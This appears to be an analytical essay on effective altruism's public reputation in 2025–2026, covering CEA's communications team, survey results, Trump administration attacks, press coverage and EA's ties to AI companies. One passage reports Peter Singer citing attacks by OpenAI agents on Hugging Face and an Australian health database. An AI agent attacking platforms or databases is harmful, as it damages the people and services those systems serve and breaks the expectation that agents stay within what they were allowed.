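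CEA started 2025 with one full-time communications employee and hoped to have seven by December. It hired five people during the year, but three employees left, so it ended with three. Few people had the skills, shared EA's values and knew the movement well, and other EA organisations wanted to hire the same people. EA's damaged reputation also made some candidates nervous about taking a job that involved repairing it.

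The small team relaunched CEA's introductory website, gained 15% more social media followers and helped the Shrimp Welfare Project prepare for an appearance on *The Daily Show*. It cut back its work with spokespeople because it didn't have enough time to coordinate them. Robinson and Howie concluded that their efforts to reach people outside the community had "not yet translated into impactful outcomes". They thought the brand had stabilised, but didn't claim that their work was the reason.

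They saw more progress inside the community. A CEA staff member wrote an April Fools' post making fun of people who call themselves merely "EA-adjacent". One reader, who had been reluctant to have EA on her CV, felt embarrassed and applied for a job at CEA.

For 2026, Robinson and Howie were preparing for *The Altruists*, a Netflix series about FTX. CEA's media relations lead told the forum user siobhanball that the team was planning its response to the series and to other shows in development. Robinson and Howie also expected EA's growth to make it harder to use as a "punching bag", because it is hard to claim that a growing movement is dead. Growth would have helped against the criticism of 2023, but the politicians who attacked EA in 2026 complained that it had too much influence.

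### What Americans knew about EA in 2025

Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and weighted the results to match the population. About 12% would say they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% would say the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. Rethink Priorities therefore asked people who said they understood EA to explain it. Between 1% and 2% of adults could do so by a generous standard, and fewer than 1% by a strict one. About as many people said they had heard of MacAskill as said they had heard of a made-up name.

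Of those who knew what EA was, 65–70% felt positive about it and 20–28% felt negative. These figures come from only about 56 people, or 1% of the 5,600 surveyed, and a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. In *Pulse 2024*, the previous round of the survey, 51% of people who met the strict standard were positive and 38% were negative. Rethink Priorities found no reliable change between the two rounds. In 2025, people who had heard of FTX gave EA lower ratings than people who hadn't.

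The public's reactions have been measured much better than those of politicians and the press. Rethink Priorities showed people a short description of EA as a philosophy and a community whose members use reasoning and evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good, for example by comparing how much charities achieve per dollar. The description ended by listing poverty, factory farming and long-term risks as the causes that EA mostly supports, and AI was the only example it gave of a long-term risk. After reading it, 57% were positive, 36% neutral and 7% negative.

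This description is close to how CEA presents EA, so the result is encouraging for the principles-first approach. But people read it at the end of a questionnaire, with nobody arguing against it, and it mentioned AI last. Rethink Priorities did not test a version saying that AI gets more attention in CEA's programs than any other cause. Showing that version to a random half of the sample would be a cheap way to find out whether knowing this makes people like EA less.

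Half of Republicans liked the description and 10% disliked it, compared with 67% and 4% of Democrats. Support had fallen slightly since the previous summer, most of all among Republicans. Very few Republicans had heard of EA before, so the administration was introducing the subject to most of its supporters when it began talking about EA the next year.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

On 15 September, Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that leading voices in the Trump administration had made EA a target that week. A Department of War account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would stay "AI DOMINANT". Two days later, Gold (2026) described a wider effort by the administration to cast effective altruists as the enemy in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*.

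In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) collected similar remarks from Pentagon leaders. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, accused EA of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Emil Michael, who oversees its research and engineering, called EA's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

Nolan and Forlini thought the attacks on EA were really aimed at AI regulation. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just given loud warnings about AI, and Trump had rejected an international slowdown. His administration was afraid of losing ground to China and of a fall in the stock market, which AI companies had pushed up. By attacking EA, opponents of regulation could discredit a much broader worry about AI before Congress passed laws to address it. EA was also easy to caricature, since about 70% of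 its members lean left and most are young, white, male and highly educated.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called organisations tied to EA a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He also accused Humans First, an AI safety campaign, of being a shadowy attempt by effective altruists to turn conservatives against the AI industry. Geoffrey Miller (2026), in *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, objected that he was a conservative, an effective altruist and a member of Humans First. Sacks was evidently right that people from EA were involved, but Miller is a conservative arguing with other conservatives under his own name, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that effective altruists are infiltrating the conservative movement.

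#### Shrimp and families

A dispute about AI regulation led White House officials to mock people who work on farmed animals, in a memo that accused EA of putting "shrimp over families". Robinson had warned of this kind of problem in 2024, saying that a large, connected community shares its risks.

The memo also exposed a difficulty with presenting EA as broader than AI. A spokesperson who answers a question about AI doom by listing EA's other causes can easily defend work on malaria, but will soon have to explain shrimp welfare, which many voters who worry about AI probably find much stranger than AI risk.

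#### Where public worry about AI comes from

Nolan and Forlini cited a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. They suggested that opposition to AI had grown since the campaign against EA began, though one poll can't show a trend. The poll does show that worry about AI extends far beyond EA, which only 1–2% of adults could describe the year before.

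People can still pick up an argument without knowing who paid to spread it. In *INVESTIGATION*, a *Stanford Review* article from late October, Wang (2026) alleged a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown through political committees, charities and research groups. EA-aligned donors do fund work on AI policy, so some of the connections are real. But paying for advocacy is normal in politics, and groups with the same funder can reach similar views without a secret plan. It would be more telling if the groups had hidden their funding or said things they didn't believe.

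### How the press described EA

According to the philosopher Peter Singer, *The Economist* put EA on its cover in October as "this century's biggest idea". Its article, dated 1 October, described how EA had conquered the world. The magazine viewed EA far more favourably than the administration did, but both treated it as very powerful.

Writers on the left accused EA of serving the technology industry. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that the Silicon Valley elite had embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. A forum user found people on Bluesky calling EA a tool of Elon Musk and big tech in the same weeks that the administration called it a threat to the AI industry.

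These accusations can't both be right about EA as a whole, but each fits some people in it. A researcher at Anthropic and a campaigner for a pause in AI development may have met in the same university EA group.

In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argued that EA's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Some evidence supports this. Technical AI safety took a much larger share of Coefficient Giving's budget in 2025 than in 2024, and many researchers in that field entered it through EA. But a week after Davis's article, Coefficient Giving promised $3.5 billion more for GiveWell's recommendations, whose beneficiaries, such as families who receive bed nets, are mostly outside EA.

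Even a general introduction to EA could start from AI. *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026) presented EA to French readers as the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution. *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026) was an exception. Scharpf, an economist trained in international development, also criticised the technology industry, but reminded effective altruists that they hadn't invented cost-effective philanthropy. CEA can't answer this complaint by saying it focuses on principles, because Scharpf's objection is that other people had those principles first.

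### What CEA said in response

Miller thought EA was facing the worst public relations crisis in its history and that its leaders were "asleep at the wheel". He wanted CEA, 80,000 Hours, Rethink Priorities and Coefficient Giving to correct falsehoods on social media, where he felt he was fighting almost alone. He was most hopeful about persuading conservative commentators with large audiences who knew little about EA. CEA's media relations manager replied that her team was taking the situation seriously and offered to tell him more by email. Sharing the details privately may have been sensible, but it told other members little about the plan.

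Many forum users disagreed with Miller. Some thought answering insults would only attract more. One said people in EA could just keep doing good and trust their reputation to recover. Another pointed out that views of EA's Wikipedia page had risen less than during the 2023 OpenAI board crisis, and far less than after FTX collapsed. Miller doubted that angry people on X look things up on Wikipedia. He is probably right, so the page views are better evidence of curiosity about EA than of hostility towards it.

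One user wrote a "Declaration of Effective Americanism", based on the idea that love of country and EA are compatible, and Miller signed it.

James Herbert of EA Netherlands estimated that CEA had spent $0.8–0.9 million on marketing and communications in 2025, or about 4% of its budget. He wanted 10–15%, with most of the extra money coming from events. CEA had said hiring was the obstacle, but Herbert wondered whether it could use agencies or contractors, or pay for communications staff in national groups. He put 80,000 Hours' marketing budget at $2–3 million a year. If he is right, 80,000 Hours, which now concentrates on AGI, spends two or three times as much on reaching the public as CEA, which is responsible for explaining EA in general.

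Robinson gave his fullest public reply to the news agency AFP, whose report eNCA published as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He saw the attention as an opportunity, because "people are curious to learn about us now". He said EA's ideas were strange enough that people could honestly misunderstand them, and that the movement could explain itself better. He granted that AI received the most emphasis of any cause but said "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He added that global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years.

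The available spending figures support what Robinson said about the money, though nobody has published a total for AI. He also volunteered what critics accuse CEA of hiding. Someone who read only his words in the AFP report would get a fairly accurate picture.

Readers would also have seen that the *New York Post* had called EA a "wacky cult". AFP told them that the movement's founding principle was to give money or time to major causes as effectively as possible, but it was covering EA because of the argument about AI.

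Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP it was good that EA had no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". CEA intended its idea of stewardship to deal with this by making someone responsible for EA's reputation without putting anyone in charge of the movement. As of September 2026, CEA had not yet built the team to do this.

### A question, or a movement wider than AI

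Singer, whose 1972 essay about a child drowning in a pond helped inspire EA, wrote the best-known defence. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), he described EA as an attempt to answer the simple question of how to do the most good. He credited it with directing $1.4 billion, through charity evaluators such as GiveWell, to charities that should save over 340,000 lives. He also pointed out that the administration attacking EA had cut aid to the world's poorest people.

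Singer accepted the link between EA and AI safety. He thought people in EA had been right to warn that AI systems might not do what humans want, and cited attacks by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face and on an Australian health database. He also said that people in EA had inspired the heads of AI companies to call for slower development. He was proud of this influence, which was close to what the administration alleged.

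Olvera, who worked on AI policy after hearing about EA, separated the two more sharply. She listed EA achievements that rarely make headlines, including early funding for campaigns to build more housing, bans on pesticides that people use to kill themselves, and work to remove lead from paint. In her view, those who think AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity are a loud minority, and some of them privately believe the risk is smaller but speak with certainty to make others act.

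Olvera's account helps rebut the claim that everyone in EA expects doom. Somebody can put the risk at 5% and still think AI is the most important problem to work on. But she gives no figures for the size of the minority, and she is inconsistent about whether EA funding makes a cause part of EA. She credits EA with housing campaigns because EA money supported them, yet treats AI safety as an increasingly separate movement although the same funder supports it too.

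### The ties to AI companies

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that humanists should take the lead on AI because EA is too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI systems inherit the future. Sacks makes almost the opposite complaint, that people in EA want to restrain the industry.

Émile Torres, a former member of the movement and now one of its harshest critics, goes further in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expecting its share sale to bring EA billions of dollars. Much of Torres's case concerns events from the FTX years, such as MacAskill's friendship with Bankman-Fried and Effective Ventures' purchase of an $18.5 million country house. Those events are good reasons to doubt the judgement of EA's leaders, but they provide little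 evidence about who controls Anthropic.

AFP reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now denies any link to EA but is considered a key figure in its early days. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading proponent of EA who works at the company. Torres is wrong to treat a company with thousands of employees as part of EA just because some of its founders were. Amodei is entitled to stop identifying with the movement, but that does not undo the years in which he shared friends, ideas and colleagues with it.

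CEA has a tie of its own, since Robinson sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust when the boards chose him to run CEA.

Robinson's reply to AFP does not answer Williams's objection. Robinson was addressing how much of EA is about AI, and "less than you think" is a fair answer to that, at least for money. Williams is asking how much influence EA and the AI companies have over each other. EA could give 90% of its money to malaria charities and still be too close to Anthropic, because that relationship depends more on a few hundred well-placed people than on where EA's money goes.

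The principles framing is therefore a good answer to a voter who thinks EA is a plot to stop AI, because many of its members work on poverty or animals, but it doesn't address the real concern about conflicts of interest. Organisations could answer that concern better by saying who has worked for which AI company, who holds its shares, and whose money they will refuse. METR already refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. EA has no leader who could impose such a rule on everyone, but CEA could publish one for itself and its funds before Anthropic's staff start giving their shares away.
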